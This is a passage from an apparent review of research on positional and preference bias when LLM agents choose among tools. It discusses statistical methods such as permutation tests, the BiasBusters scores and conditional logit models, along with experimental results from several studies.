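Holm's method, used both by Wang and by Yuan and Yuan, corrects for this by setting a stricter threshold. With 70 tests, the smallest p-value has to be below 0.05/70, or about 0.0007, the next smallest below 0.05/69, and so on until one fails. The order test in the example would pass if its p-value of 0.0005 were the smallest of the 70. Wang tested four kinds of praise on GPT-5.4-nano, each by itself and all four combined. After he corrected for these five tests, two of the kinds had no significant effect by themselves.

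No correction helps if p-values are wrongly reported as zero, because zero is below any threshold. In a genetics example from Phipson and Smyth, a researcher tests 30,000 genes with 1,000 relabellings each. About 30 genes would get a p-value of zero by chance even if none had any real effect.

Researchers should also decide in advance what counts as a choice. The example's table has no row for runs where the model calls both tools, as GPT-4.1 sometimes did with identical copies, or calls no tool. Dropping such runs could distort the result if they are more common in one order than in the other. Wang limited replies to 64 tokens, which cut off 6% of them before the model had finished writing the call. He could still count these replies because a model writes the tool's name before its arguments.

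### When the model changes during the test

An order test assumes that only the order changed between runs. This assumption can fail without the researcher knowing, since a provider may update the model behind an API at any time.

Blankenstein and colleagues had this problem with DeepSeek. In their first experiments, the model's choices for some groups of tools varied unusually widely between repeated runs, but the variation disappeared when they ran the experiment again. They had used the general model name `deepseek-chat`, which always points to the latest version. DeepSeek had updated the model without notice, so one run had used a different model from the others. They replaced all their DeepSeek results with new runs from a single version.

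The large variation revealed this update. An update could be more misleading in a two-order test if the researcher ran every request in order AB one day and in order BA the next. If the model changed overnight, the change would look exactly like an order effect, and the permutation test would give it a small p-value.

Using a dated model version, where the provider offers one, reduces this risk. Interleaving trials of the two orders also reduces it, because an update then affects both about equally. Li and colleagues interleaved the orders by shuffling their trials, and recorded the dates of their API calls.

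Researchers can also check directly whether the model has been updated. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes a cheap method of repeatedly sending the same one-token prompt and recording the probabilities of possible next tokens. These vary a little even when the model stays the same, so the method uses a statistical test to detect a real shift. If an API doesn't return the probabilities, a researcher can rerun some of the first requests at the end and see whether the choices have changed by more than the usual noise.

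## How are position and preference measured together?

Researchers can measure position and preference together by rotating the tool list and then either scoring how unevenly the calls fall across tools and across slots, as Blankenstein and colleagues did in *BiasBusters*, or fitting a statistical model with a separate coefficient for each influence, as Li and colleagues did. Both methods estimate how strong a pattern is, whereas a permutation test shows whether chance could explain it.

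### Ten groups of interchangeable tools

To build their benchmark, Blankenstein and colleagues started from common tasks such as translating text and forecasting the weather. For each task, they searched RapidAPI's catalogue for tools with similar documentation, and GPT-4 flagged any that couldn't do the same job. They then refined the results by hand into ten groups of five tools.

For each group, GPT-4 also wrote 100 requests that any of the five tools should be able to answer. When its requests favoured one provider, for instance by mentioning a feature of that company's service, the researchers had it fill in neutral templates instead. They reviewed all 1,000 requests by hand.

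The researchers tested seven models, all from 2025 or earlier, at a temperature of 0.5. Each model wrote brief reasoning and then made at most one tool call. The five rotations of the list gave 500 choices per group, and they ran the experiment three times.

### Two distances from an even split

The choices in each group give two sets of shares: how often the model called each tool, and how often it called whatever was in each slot. Blankenstein and colleagues compare both with an even split, which for five tools is 20% each. Their measure is the total variation distance, or half the sum of the absolute differences. For K tools:

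```
API bias        = 1/2 × sum over tools of |tool's share − 1/K|
positional bias = 1/2 × sum over slots of |slot's share − 1/K|
```

If one tool gets 60% of the calls and the other four get 10% each, the differences from an even 20% share are 40, 10, 10, 10 and 10 points. These add up to 80 points, and the API bias is half of that, or 0.40. This is the share of calls that would have to move to other tools to make the split even. The highest possible score for five tools is 0.8, because a tool that gets every call would keep a fifth of them in an even split.

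The combined score is the average of the two. These are the results, averaged over the ten groups and three runs:

| Model | API bias | Positional bias | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.365 | 0.306 | 0.335 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.370 | 0.325 | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 0.249 | 0.504 | 0.377 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.330 | 0.168 | 0.249 |
| ToolLLaMA | 0.277 | 0.391 | 0.334 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.320 | 0.336 | 0.328 |
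| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.331 | 0.423 | 0.377 |

DeepSeek depended most on position, with a positional bias of 0.504, and Qwen3 235B depended least, with 0.168. If only the first slot got more than a fifth of the calls, these scores mean that DeepSeek chose the first tool about 70% of the time and Qwen about 37%.

Sampling noise can't account for scores this large. An agent that picked one of five tools at random would score about 0.04 over 500 calls, because random choices rarely split exactly evenly. The scores also barely changed between the three runs, with standard deviations of 0.022 or less. But those runs used the same tools and requests, so they don't show how much the scores would change with ten different groups.

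Within a group, a model usually had either a high API bias and a low positional bias, or the reverse. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that models rely more on position when no tool clearly dominates. But some of this trade-off follows from how the two biases are calculated. When the list rotates, an agent that always calls the same tool uses every slot equally, so its positional bias must be zero. Likewise, an agent that always takes the first slot calls every tool equally, so its API bias must be zero, even if it would strongly prefer one tool when position didn't matter.

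### Different agents with the same scores

With five tools, an agent that always picks the first slot has a positional bias of 0.8 and an API bias of 0, which average to 0.4. An agent that always picks the same provider has a positional bias of 0 and an API bias of 0.8, so its average is also 0.4. Shuffling the list would help only with the agent that picks by position.

The separate positional and API bias scores are more useful than the combined score, which averages them. Blankenstein and colleagues interpret the combined scores as meaning that roughly 30–40% of the selection probability would have to move to achieve fairness, but that isn't true of either of these agents. The agent that always picks the first slot would have to move 80% of its calls to spread them evenly across slots, but its calls are already spread evenly across tools. Among the real models, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 mini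 have the same combined score, 0.377, although DeepSeek's positional bias is twice its API bias and GPT-4.1 mini's two scores are much closer together.

Even the separate scores don't show the direction of the effect. An agent that always picks the last tool gets the same positional bias score as one that always picks the first.

Like an order gap of zero, a score of zero can hide a large order effect. Here are three invented agents that choose between tools A and B, with every request run in both orders:

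| How the agent chooses | API bias | Positional bias | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tosses a fair coin for every call | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Takes the first slot for half the requests and the second slot for the other half | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| Calls A for half the requests and B for the other half, in either order | 0 | 0 | 0% |

An agent that chooses by list position and an agent that chooses by tool identity both appear perfectly unbiased on these scores, and only the flip rate distinguishes them.

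The scores also depend on which tools the model sees. Blankenstein and colleagues gave Qwen3 235B smaller lists drawn from their five sentiment-analysis tools, using the ones it had chosen most, the ones it had chosen least, or a random selection. The maximum score changes with the length of the list (0.5 for two tools), so they expressed each score as a percentage of its maximum. With two tools, both biases varied widely depending on the pair, and adding tools didn't raise or lower them steadily. The positional bias of 0.168 is therefore a result for Qwen with these tools, and might not hold for others.

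### Is an even split the right standard?

Blankenstein and colleagues define bias as favouring some tools "for reasons unrelated to the APIs' true relevance or utility". But the formula for API bias has no term for utility, so it counts every departure from an even split as bias, even one that favours a better tool.

This would be harmless if the tools in each group were equally good. The researchers checked that the tools could do the same job but reported no comparison of speed, price or accuracy, and they acknowledge that a favoured tool may be worse than its rivals. One of their results also suggests that the tools differ in quality. After they replaced GPT-4.1 mini's choice with a random draw from the suitable tools, one weather tool still got too few calls, perhaps because the model had trouble using it correctly.

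In *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents*, Chu, Xiang and Zhang (2026) sent 200 questions to three web-search providers that share an interface (Tavily, Brave and DuckDuckGo). The providers differed in cost, speed, reliability and the quality of the answers they led to. Tavily gave the best result most often, but the other two each did best on a substantial number of questions. Choosing the best provider for each question with hindsight raised answer quality by 11.8% over the best single provider and cut costs by 37.5%.

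In another of their tests, three interchangeable question-answering services had accuracies of 64.3%, 52.0% and 12.3%. An agent that always used the most accurate service would have the highest possible API bias but be right 64% of the time, compared with about 43% for an agent that split its calls evenly and had an API bias of zero.

An agent usually can't tell which tool is more reliable, because tool descriptions rarely give error rates. If it favors one tool, that is therefore not evidence that the tool is the best. An even split is a reasonable baseline for judging whether providers get equal business, but a poor one for judging whether users get good results.

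Positional bias doesn't have this problem. If the list rotated, an agent that always picked the best tool would choose each slot equally often, so an even split across slots is the right standard even when the tools differ in quality.

### A separate coefficient for each influence

Li and colleagues used a conditional logit, in which each tool in the list gets a score. The score is the sum of a part for the tool's features and a part for its position. The chance that the agent picks the tool in position i is then:

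```
P(i) = exp(β·x_i + γ_i) / sum over all positions j of exp(β·x_j + γ_j)
```

Here x is 1 if the tool has the feature under study, such as a fuller description, and 0 if it doesn't. β is how much the feature adds to a tool's score, and γ is how much the tool's position adds. Only differences between scores matter, so Li and colleagues set γ to 0 for the last position and measured the others against it. The tools in each comparison were otherwise alike, so everything else cancels out.

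Suppose tool A has the feature and tool B doesn't, and an agent picks A in 88.1% of trials when A is first and 50% when A is second. The coefficients follow from the odds, which are the chance of picking A divided by the chance of picking B:

1. When A is first, it has both advantages, so its score is β + γ and B's is 0. The odds are 88.1/11.9, or about 7.4, and the natural logarithm of 7.4 is 2. So β + γ = 2.
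2. When A is second, its score is β and B's is γ. The odds are 50/50, or 1, and the logarithm of 1 is 0. So β − γ = 0.
3. Both β and γ are therefore 1.

A coefficient of 1 multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. The feature and the first slot have equally strong effects here, so when one tool has the feature and the other is in the first slot, the agent chooses each equally often.

With real data, a computer finds the coefficients that make the observed choices most likely. Li and colleagues did this separately for each model, task, feature and list length.

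The conditional logit can give a different picture from the *BiasBusters* scores, because a position effect of constant strength changes fewer choices when the agent has a strong preference. The table keeps γ at 1 and varies β:

| β | γ | A chosen when first | A chosen when second | API bias | Positional bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 73.1% | 26.9% | 0 | 0.23 |
| 1 | 1 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 0.19 | 0.19 |
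| 3 | 1 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 0.43 | 0.05 |

The positional bias falls from 0.23 to 0.05 even though the first slot adds the same amount to a tool's score each time. A model could therefore have a high positional bias in one *BiasBusters* group and a low one in another, even if it favours early slots equally strongly in both. A developer needs the shares to predict how many calls would move if the list were reordered. The coefficients are better for comparing how strongly position affects choices between closely matched tools and between less closely matched ones.

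*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) shows that language models choose each token by a rule with exactly this mathematical form. The model gives every possible token a score and divides the scores by the temperature, and the results determine each token's probability. The match is less exact for tool choices, because a tool's name usually takes several tokens and the model may write out reasoning before naming the tool.

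Temperature therefore affects the size of the coefficients. If the agent in the example chose with a single token, halving the temperature would double both coefficients to 2, and it would pick A 98.2% of the time when A was first. Li and colleagues left each model at its provider's default temperature. If those defaults differ, one model may have a larger γ partly because its choices are less random.

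### When position decides every choice

The calculation fails if an agent never varies, as when Qwen3.7-Plus always picked the first of two order-placing tools. The probability the formula predicts can approach 100% but never reach it, so raising γ always improves the fit slightly, and no finite value is best. Statisticians call this separation because one variable perfectly separates the options the agent chose from those it rejected.

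Because of separation, these trials can't identify Qwen's preference. A β of 0 with a γ of 20 fits its choices almost perfectly, and would mean that Qwen has no preference between the tools. A β of 5 with a γ of 25 also fits almost perfectly, but would mean that Qwen would pick the tool with the feature more than 99% of the time if position had no effect. The trials show only that any preference was too weak to overcome the effect of the first slot.

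Software may still report an estimate when data are separated. *No rationale for 1 variable per 10 events criterion*, a study of the related method of logistic regression, explains that these estimates can vary considerably because programs use different rules for when to stop searching. In Li and colleagues' three-tool email comparisons, Qwen's estimated coefficients for the server name and the description were both 5.64. In the order-placing task, its coefficients for the server name, the tool name and the description were all 0.03. Real preferences would be unlikely to match so exactly. The matches probably come from the order in which the tools appeared across trials.

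Preferences can cause separation too. When asked to create a GitHub issue, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen always picked a tool that listed its parameters separately over one that bundled them. The direction of that preference is clear, but its size is unknown.

Near-separation can also make a strong effect look uncertain. GPT-5.4 mini picked a tool with separate parameters in at least 93% of trials. Its coefficient for the same parameter difference was 16.23, but the 95% confidence interval included zero, which researchers often read as no clear effect. Li and colleagues also report the raw shares, which are a better guide in such cases.

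*An investigation of penalization and data augmentation to improve convergence* identifies strong effects and too little information in the data as the two main causes of separation. It describes Firth's logistic regression, which adds a penalty to the calculation so that estimates are always finite. A finite estimate may still be uninformative. For two tools in balanced positions, a similar penalty would put Qwen's β at about zero because its choices give no evidence of a preference for either tool.

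If Qwen kept picking the first tool, repeating the same trials wouldn't show how close it came to picking another. For models with open weights, researchers can measure this by reading the token scores, as Buchanan and Foster did in their study of investment choices.

### When the two effects don't add

The conditional logit assumes that feature and position effects add, so the first slot gives the same boost to every tool, and a feature gives the same boost in every slot. Wang's results contradict this assumption. Adding praise to a tool's description raised the share of trials in which GPT-5.4-nano picked it from 76% to 94% when the tool was first, and from 29% to 98% when it was second.

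Praise multiplied a tool's odds of being picked by about 5 when it was listed first and about 130 when it was listed second. If the multiplier had been 5 in both positions, the praised tool would have won about 67% of trials when listed second, far below the actual 98%. The figure of 130 is imprecise because it depends on the few trials in which the model rejected the praised tool. Even if the tool had won 94% of trials when listed second, the multiplier would have been about 38.

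The position effect can also change direction. GPT-5.4-nano's order gap was +72 points when the listings were identical. It was −71 points when one tool had praise but a numeric limit too low for the job, and the other had no praise but could do the job. With a constant positive γ, the gap could shrink towards zero as the tools became more different, but it could not become negative. Wang chose these analyses after seeing the data, so they are weaker evidence than the preregistered ones, although a reversal this large is unlikely to be noise.

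Buchanan and Foster had seven open models choose between two investments, presented in both orders. Position decided none of the 1,260 choices when one investment was better in both return and risk, 14% when a higher return came with more risk, and 42% when the two were about equally attractive to the model. This pattern fits the assumption of a constant position effect, which would change only close decisions. But for Qwen 3 8B, the estimated effect was +0.30 with one set of investment pairs and −0.97 with another, so it was not constant. The first option also always had the label "A", so some of the effect may come from the label.

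A feature's coefficient can also depend on the other tools in the list. Under a conditional logit, adding a third tool doesn't change the odds between the original two, as long as their position effects stay the same. Li and colleagues found that this didn't hold for three email tools. When only one tool had a fuller description, Gemini's coefficient for that feature was 3.50, a strong preference. When two of the three had one, it was −1.83, so Gemini favoured the tool with the short description. The pooled estimate of 0.55 suggests a mild preference for fuller descriptions, which is wrong for both kinds of list.

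Differences between requests cause a similar problem. If an agent takes the first slot for half the requests and the second slot for the other half, the conditional logit gives a γ of zero, and the *BiasBusters* scores are also zero. Li and colleagues avoided this problem in one case by separating two wordings of the same GitHub request. Qwen's coefficient for tools with separate owner and repository fields was 6.05 when the request gave the two names separately and −1.01 when it gave them as a single path. They could separate the wordings because they had written the requests in matched pairs, but a developer working from an agent's ordinary traffic may not know which differences matter.

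## When do differences between tools outweigh position?

Differences between tools outweigh position most reliably when only one tool can do what the user asked. They can also outweigh it when every tool would work, if the model responds strongly enough to the difference. But position doesn't always matter less as tools become easier to tell apart. In one of Wang's tests, GPT-5.4-nano instead went from favouring the first slot to favouring the second just as strongly.

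### When only one tool can do the job

In one experiment, Li and colleagues changed the request and kept their two email tools the same. Only one of the tools had an optional `cc` field. They wrote 50 pairs of requests that differed only in whether the user wanted to copy someone in, and ran each request with the tools in both orders.

The five models chose the first-listed tool in 81% to 100% of trials when the user didn't ask for a copy. When the user did ask, the position effect disappeared. All five models chose the tool with the `cc` field in every valid trial, even when it was listed second, and copied in the right address.

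A confusing parameter name can undo this. When the recipient field in the tool with `cc` was named `recipient_id` instead of `to`, GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro chose that tool for only 53% to 67% of the requests that needed a copy. Otherwise they chose the tool that couldn't copy anyone in. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus still chose correctly every time. Li and colleagues suggest that `recipient_id` looks like a field for an account identifier, so models may have treated neither tool as a full match for the request. They don't report these choices by position, so it is unclear whether order contributed to the errors.

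Wang tested tools with limits on where they work or which languages they handle. In one example, the user wanted a forecast for Nairobi, and one of the two weather tools covered only the United States. GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini never chose a tool with the wrong coverage, regardless of the order or how much praise the tool's description contained, so the order gap was zero. In Wang's exploratory trials, however, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a praised tool with the wrong coverage 18% of the time.

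A study of records that agents look up through tools found that instructions can also override position. In *The Default Trap*, Xueqi Li, Ning and Kong (2026) gave three models customer-service tasks in which the agent could check either of two orders or reservations first. (Xiaofan Li, who ran the email experiment, is a different researcher.) When the prompt contained no plan, reversing the list of records changed how often the agent checked a given record first by 63 to 98 percentage points. When the prompt included a plan that put one record first, the agents followed it almost every time, regardless of the list's order.

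### When every tool would work

A difference that outweighs position for one model may have no effect on another. Li and colleagues offered models two tools for placing an order, one with separate parameters and one that grouped the same parameters into a single object. GPT-5.4 mini chose the tool with separate parameters in 97% of trials and the first-listed tool in only 51%, so position hardly affected it. Claude chose separate parameters in 76% of trials. Gemini had no such preference, but chose the tool with the fuller description in 81% of trials where the descriptions differed. Qwen chose the first-listed tool in every trial, whichever field differed.

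Some small differences in wording outweigh position for all five models. When a field was called `recipient_id` in one email tool and `to` in the other, the models chose the `recipient_id` tool in only 1% to 10% of trials. That tool was listed first in half the trials, so even when it came first, the models chose it at most a fifth of the time. Calling the field `receiver` had much less effect, and that tool got 35% to 51% of the choices. When both tools' fields had the same explanations, the penalty for `recipient_id` mostly disappeared.

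Real tools usually differ in several ways at once, so Li and colleagues ran an experiment with two email tools that differed in server name, tool name, description and parameter names. Each of these four fields had two versions, and each tool got one of them. The experiment covered every way of assigning the versions to the tools, in both list orders, which made 2⁵ = 32 conditions. With 50 requests in each condition, there were 1,600 trials per model.

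Parameter names mattered more than position for GPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen. The more common parameter names multiplied a tool's odds of being chosen by about 16 to 90 (coefficients of 2.79 to 4.50), while the first slot multiplied them by about 2 to 12 (coefficients of 0.71 to 2.46). Claude's estimates were too imprecise to compare.

Qwen's results suggest that the position effect itself shrinks when tools differ in more ways. In the two-tool email comparison, where only the description differed, position determined every choice. In the four-field experiment, a fuller description added 3.40 to a tool's score, while the first slot added at most 2.46. If the first slot always gave the same boost, the better-described tool should often have won from second place in the simpler comparison, but it never did. This evidence is only suggestive because the fuller descriptions were worded differently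 in the two experiments.

Wang's trials with praise show how strong a difference between tools must be to outweigh the first slot. The table gives the share of trials in which the model chose the second-listed tool when only that tool's description contained praise. A share above 50% means praise outweighed position.

| Praise for the second-listed tool | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|
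| None | 29% | 8% |
| Promise of good results ("Leave your users delighted") | 53% | 24% |
| Endorsement by experts | 56% | 47% |
| Popularity with developers | 67% | 42% |
| Superlative ("A world-class weather forecast tool") | 86% | 79% |
| All four kinds | 98% | 82% |

For GPT-5.4-nano, each kind of praise alone outweighed the first slot, although the two weakest only just did. For GPT-5.4-mini, only a superlative or all four kinds together outweighed it. Wang split the results in this table by position only after seeing the data.

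None of this praise describes what the tool can do, so a difference between tools can outweigh position without giving the user a better tool.

### When the second slot has the advantage

Wang also tested tools with numeric limits. In one task, the user wanted to email a newsletter to 120 subscribers in a single message. One tool allowed 3 recipients per message and had a description full of praise, while the other allowed 500 and was described without praise. The remaining tasks involved file management, web search and calendar booking.

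This table compares the order gaps in those trials with the gaps for other pairs of tools, including pairs from the held-out domains. Negative gaps again indicate a preference for the second slot.

| Difference between the tools | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.4-nano, held-out | GPT-5.4-mini | GPT-5.4-mini, held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (identical listings) | +72 | +65 | +72 | +35 |
| Equivalent listings with neutral wording | +47 | +5 | +78 | +30 |
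| One tool has the wrong coverage | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Praised tool's numeric limit is too small, stated in prose | −71 | −58 | −14 | 0 |
| Same limits in separate fields, with praise | −48 | −43 | −26 | 0 |
| Same limits in separate fields, without praise | −20 | −13 | 0 | 0 |

The gaps in the first two rows come from the preregistered analysis. The comparison of gaps across conditions is post hoc, and so is the breakdown of how much the separate fields and the removal of praise each contributed.

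The order gap of −71 means that GPT-5.4-nano chose the second-listed tool in about 86% of trials. When the listings were identical, it chose the first-listed tool in the same share of trials. It picked the suitable tool only 49% of the time overall, which, given the order gap, implies about 13% when that tool came first and 85% when it came second. Putting the best match at the top of the list would have made this model's choices much worse.

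The structured version separated each tool's function from its limit, with a labelled line such as "Capability limit: Maximum recipients per message: 500". Wang first moved the praise into its own field and then removed it. GPT-5.4-nano chose the suitable tool in 49% of trials before these changes, 75% after the first and 88% after the second. Most of this improvement came from trials where the suitable tool was listed first, in which the share rose from about 13% to 51% and then to 78%. When the suitable tool was listed second, the share rose from 85% to nearly 100%.

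GPT-5.4-mini improved only when the praise was removed. When the limits were moved into fields but the praise stayed, it made a suitable choice 87% of the time, compared with 89% when the limits were in prose, and its bias towards the second slot became somewhat stronger. Without praise, it chose correctly every time in either order.

Praise makes the reversal larger, but GPT-5.4-nano also favoured the second slot in some trials without praise. In the file-management task, which involved a 300 MB file, the model chose a tool with a 5 MB limit over one with a 2 GB limit half the time, even with no praise in either listing. Wang doesn't give a separate order gap for this task, but it must have been at least 70 points in favour of the second slot. The gap over all 11 task areas was −9 points, and the other tasks had too few wrong choices to account for more than about a quarter of it.

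The difference in file limits was large and decisive, but the model had to compare megabytes with gigabytes to use it. Coverage limits were easier to compare, since one tool plainly excluded the place or language in the request. This fits the idea that position matters when a model has trouble judging a difference, even an important one. Wang notes that six applications with numeric limits, including the two held-out ones, are too few to establish the cause.

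### Longer lists

The number of tools seems to matter less than which tools they are. When Blankenstein and colleagues gave Qwen3 235B lists of two to five sentiment-analysis tools, removing tools could make either bias stronger or weaker, depending on which ones were left. Results varied less from one selection to another with three or four tools than with two, but the biases weren't consistently weaker. The test covered only one model and one group of tools, and no list had more than five.

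Li and colleagues found that position hid most other effects in two-tool lists. In the email task, only 2 of the 20 estimates had a confidence interval that excluded zero. With five tools, preferences for particular parameters were much clearer. Across the email and order-placing tasks, the estimates for parameters were positive for every model, and 8 of the 10 had intervals that excluded zero.

This doesn't necessarily mean position matters less in longer lists. The researchers ran about 100 trials for each two-tool comparison and 1,000 for each five-tool one, so the five-tool estimates were more precise. The longer lists also included two or three tools with the feature a model preferred, so the model could choose the earliest of those and follow both its preference for the feature and its tendency to pick earlier tools. In half of the two-tool trials, the preferred tool came second, so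 the model had to choose between the feature and the earlier position.

A strong enough preference for one tool can persist in a longer list. Wang ran exploratory trials with five tools, only one of which had sales language in its description. DeepSeek-V3, o4-mini and GPT-5.4-mini chose that tool every time, wherever it appeared in the list. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose it in 47% of trials; an even split would have been 20%.

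### Is position only a tie-breaker?

If position were only a tie-breaker, it would decide between tools that seem equally good and have no effect when one is clearly better. The email test fits this well, and so does a trade-off that Blankenstein and colleagues found. Their groups of tools tended to show either a strong preference for one provider or a strong position effect, although part of this trade-off follows automatically from how the researchers calculated the two biases.

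Another experiment by Blankenstein and colleagues fits less well with the idea that models choose by position when they have no good reason to prefer a tool. They replaced the names and descriptions of tools and their parameters with random text, which removed most of the information a model could use to judge them. Across rotations of the list, calls became more concentrated on particular tools, whereas choosing by position would have spread them more evenly. Gemini 2.5 Flash's API bias reached about 0.42, compared with 0.365 for the original tools. A model may still respond to differences between meaningless descriptions.

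*When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tests this more directly with three decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. Munot first gave them five copies of a correct tool, in all five rotations. Liquid AI's d1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions each chose the copy listed first in 98% of answers. TypeSafe AI's Jev did so in 36%; an even split would be 20%.

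For 2,795 of the same requests, Munot also offered ten tools, only one of them correct, and moved the correct tool from first place to tenth. If position only broke ties, this should have made no difference:

| Model | Chose the first of five copies | Accuracy with the correct tool first | Accuracy with the correct tool tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 36% | 78% | 80% |
| Liquid d1 | 98% | 69% | 74% |
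| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | 98% | 80% | 67% |

Liquid d1 used position almost only as a tie-breaker. It nearly always chose the first of several copies of a tool, but it was slightly more accurate when the correct tool came last. GPT-6 Luna Decisions had the same preference among copies, yet its accuracy fell by 13 points when the correct tool moved to tenth place. So a strong preference for the first copy didn't predict whether position would also lead a model to choose the wrong tool.

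When AI agents shop for products, position can also outweigh differences that matter to users. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025) fitted a conditional logit to agents' choices, with coefficients for position, price and customer rating. For one language model, being in first place rather than last added 2.01 to a product's score, while doubling the price subtracted about 1.8. A product in first place could therefore cost about 2.2 times as much as an otherwise identical product in last place and be equally likely to be chosen. Telling the agent to ignore position barely changed this. When the prompt also told it to prioritise price, the product in first place could cost only about 20% more.

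Position therefore does more than break ties for some models and tasks. The clearest example among tools is the file-management task, where one tool plainly couldn't handle the file but GPT-5.4-nano still mostly chose whichever came second. The same model's preference also reversed, which a tie-breaker favouring the first slot can't explain.

How often agents face close choices depends on how the host builds the list. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (2026) examined 2,766 tools from 195 working servers chosen at random. Only 2.8% had a description nearly identical to another tool's, and both tools were always on the same server. A host that connects to a few unrelated servers may rarely offer near-copies from competing providers, but one that searches a large catalogue for email tools is much more likely to, because the search returns similar tools.

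## Does the order of the list change whether the agent completes its task?

The order of the tool list can change whether an agent completes its task, but the size of the effect is uncertain because most studies compared only two orders. In shorter lists, reordering has changed success rates by about 2 to 14 percentage points. In lists of several hundred tools, moving the right tool changed some models' accuracy by more than 40 points.

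A strong position effect doesn't always harm the user. If two email tools both work, the message goes out whichever one the agent picks. If only one works and the agent picks the other, it may notice the error and try again. Task success therefore depends on the agent's first choice, how well it recovers from errors, and how many calls the host allows.

### Early results from short lists

*What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on two sets of 200 tasks from ToolBench, a benchmark built on real web services. Each task came with about five tools. The agent picked a tool, read the result and decided what to do next. It succeeded only if it used every required tool within a step limit. The researchers then shuffled each task's list of tools and ran the agents again.

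DeepSeek-V2-Chat, an open model, fell from 41% to 27% on one set and from 40% to 32.5% on the other. On that second set, GPT-3.5 fell from 54% to 51%. Huang and colleagues concluded that stronger models are less sensitive to order, but two models are too few to show this. Munot's later test also counts against that conclusion, because OpenAI's much newer GPT-6 Luna Decisions lost 13 points when the correct tool moved from first place to tenth.

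DeepSeek's success rate fell from 40% to 32.5% after the shuffle, a net loss of 15 tasks out of 200. Because a paired test did not find this drop statistically significant, at least 59 tasks must have changed outcome, with at least 37 going from success to failure and at least 22 going from failure to success.

The shuffle may not have caused all those changes, because the open models ran at a temperature of 0.5 and their choices varied from run to run anyway. When Huang and colleagues ran another open model, Mixtral-8x7B, three times with the same settings, it solved 57 tasks in the first run and 20 others only in the reruns. They didn't compare the shuffling test with a rerun in the original order, so we can't tell how much of DeepSeek's drop was noise.

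### Lists with hundreds of tools

Kate, Pedapati and colleagues at IBM tested much longer lists in *LongFuncEval* (2025). For each of 858 requests from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, they listed the correct tool among randomly chosen tools from the same benchmark, placing it 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way down. The lists ranged from 8,192 tokens (about 49 tools) to 120,000 tokens (about 741 tools). To save money, they tested GPT-4o at only three positions and three lengths.

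Each answer was scored by comparing the model's call, including its arguments, with the correct one, without running the tool. This measures one step of a task, but an agent that gets that step wrong has to recover before it can succeed.

The correct tool's depth mattered more as the lists grew, and the best depth differed between models. This table shows accuracy on the benchmark's simplest requests with 120,000 tokens of tools:

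| Model | Accuracy at worst depth | Accuracy at best depth | Where the model did better |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolACE-8B | 28% | 71% | Later in the list |
| BitAgent-8B | 12% | 57% | Later in the list |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 19% | 32% | Later in the list |
| Granite 3.1 8B | 8% | 18% | Near either end |
| QwQ-32B | 14% | 45% | Apparently near the start |
| GPT-4o | 74% | 83% | Little difference |

Kate and colleagues describe these patterns for every model except QwQ-32B, whose entry is an inference from two sets of published figures. The model's lowest accuracy at the 10% depth, across all list lengths, equals its highest accuracy at any depth in the longest list.

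These results are consistent with the strong preference for the first slot in short lists, because the correct tool was never first. At a depth of 10% in a list of 741 tools, about 74 others came before it. Moving the correct tool would not have restored performance on the longest lists. Llama reached 93% under its best conditions but no more than 32% at any depth in the longest list, so length hurt performance more than position did.

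Some of the accuracy lost as the lists grew came from formatting errors and from calling the right function with the wrong arguments, rather than from choosing the wrong tool. The study tested models from 2025 or earlier, and many hosts with large catalogues now load tools on demand instead of listing them all.

### Alphabetical order against a shuffle

*OSWorld-MCP* (Jia, Liao and colleagues, 2025) tested tool order in a setting closer to everyday work. Its agents operate a computer, and at each step they can either call a tool or use the mouse and keyboard. A retriever selects the tools for the application in use, and the benchmark lists them alphabetically. The researchers shuffled the tool descriptions for one model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a limit of 15 steps per task.

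They had already divided the 361 tasks by whether at least one tool could make the work more efficient:

| Measure | Alphabetical | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Success on all 361 tasks | 20.5% | 22.7% |
| Success on 250 tasks where a tool could help | 24.9% | 24.7% |
| Success on 111 tasks where no tool could help | 9.9% | 18.0% |
| Share of those 111 tasks solved without calling a tool | 8.7% | 17.1% |

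The whole gain came from tasks where tools offered no advantage. Jia and colleagues suggest that the model tends to call a suitable tool wherever it appears in the list, but that when no tool is suitable, the model may get hints about other ways to solve the task from the order of the descriptions.

The last row of the table makes this explanation harder to assess. The agent completed about nine more of the 111 tasks, and the number it solved without a tool call rose by about the same amount. To explain the gain, the shuffle would have had to improve the agent's work with the mouse and keyboard. It could have done this by making the agent less likely to try unhelpful tools, which would leave more of its 15 steps for that work. But the paper doesn't report how often the agent tried such tools and then failed.

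Chance could also explain the difference. If each score came from a single run, a rise from 11 to 20 successes in 111 tasks would have a p-value of about 0.08 in a test that treats the two runs as independent. Jia and colleagues averaged three runs for their main results because the scores fluctuated, but they don't say how many runs they used for the shuffle. The evidence would be stronger if they used three for each order.

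Order may still have affected results on the other 250 tasks, even though the score barely changed, because the shuffle could have helped on some tasks and hurt on as many others. Removing the retriever and listing all 158 tools lowered overall success from 20.5% to 15.5%, more than twice the change from shuffling.

### Putting tools in the order a task needs them

In tasks with several steps, some tools need information that only other tools can provide. *The Menu Is an Execution Prior* (Yan, Lin and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to email the receipt for an order. The request contains the order number but not the receipt or the customer's email address, so the agent has to look up the order, create the receipt and find the address before it can send the email.

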